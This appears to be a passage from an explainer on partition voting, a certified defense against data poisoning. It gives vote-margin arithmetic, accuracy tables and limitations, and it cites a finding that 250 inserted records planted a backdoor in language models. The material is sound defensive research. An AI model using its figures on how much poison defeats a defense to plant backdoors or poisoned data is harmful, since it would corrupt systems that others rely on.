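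Because an example's part depends only on its own contents, an attacker who inserts a record can't move any other record. The insertion changes one part, so it changes at most one vote. If *n*₁ models vote for the winning answer and *n*₂ for the runner-up, the number of insertions that the result can withstand is

(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2, rounded down

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one.

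Suppose the vote is 700 to 300. Each insertion can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After 199 insertions, the original winner still leads by at least 501 to 499. The 200th can produce a tie, which changes the result only if the tie rule favours the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part, so the same vote withstands only about 100 alterations.

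The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poison looks like. It also covers backdoors, because every input gets its own vote, whether or not it contains a trigger. Developers can calculate the guarantee without a clean dataset. If the vote on the suspect data is 700 to 300, removing any 199 examples would leave the answer unchanged, so 199 poisoned examples can't have caused it. But the vote doesn't show which examples are poisoned, or whether any are.

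The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on the simpler handwritten digits of MNIST. The last column gives the number of training images that could be inserted or deleted with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Guarantee for at least half of test images |
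|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

When the CIFAR-10 training set is split into 1,000 parts, each model is trained on only about 50 pictures, and the models' vote is wrong more often than right. In Khaddaj and colleagues' tests, a single model of a different design, trained on all the pictures, was right about 87% of the time.

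Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn visual features from all the images while using only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and withstood 392 changed labels for at least half of the test images.

Training many models needn't take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used smaller models when they split the data into more parts. On 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, 16 small models took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. But the 16 models took roughly six to eight times as long to label 50,000 test pictures, and their vote can withstand at most eight insertions.

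A developer would need at least 500 models and a unanimous vote to withstand 250 insertions, the number that created a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Training that many large language models is hardly practical. Voting also works best with a fixed list of possible answers, which a chatbot doesn't have.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoned data any method can withstand. If the conjecture is right, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit when it uses the learning method that needs the least data, so a better defense might not withstand much more.

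Splitting the data reduces accuracy more for small groups. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few examples, and splitting the data spreads those examples thinly. If a hospital divided its 10,000 records into 1,000 parts and trained a model on each, a group with 600 records would average 0.6 records per part, and more than half of the models would be trained without any records from that group.

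Partition voting also does not protect against historical bias, because the bias is present in every part. Suppose a much larger version of the hiring file has the same unfair labels throughout. After the split, each of the 1,000 parts has roughly the same gap between men's and women's invitation rates, so most of the models learn the same preference and vote accordingly. The more consistent the managers were, the wider the margin and the stronger the guarantee against forged records. An unfair vote of 950 to 50 to reject a qualified woman would withstand about 450 forged records.
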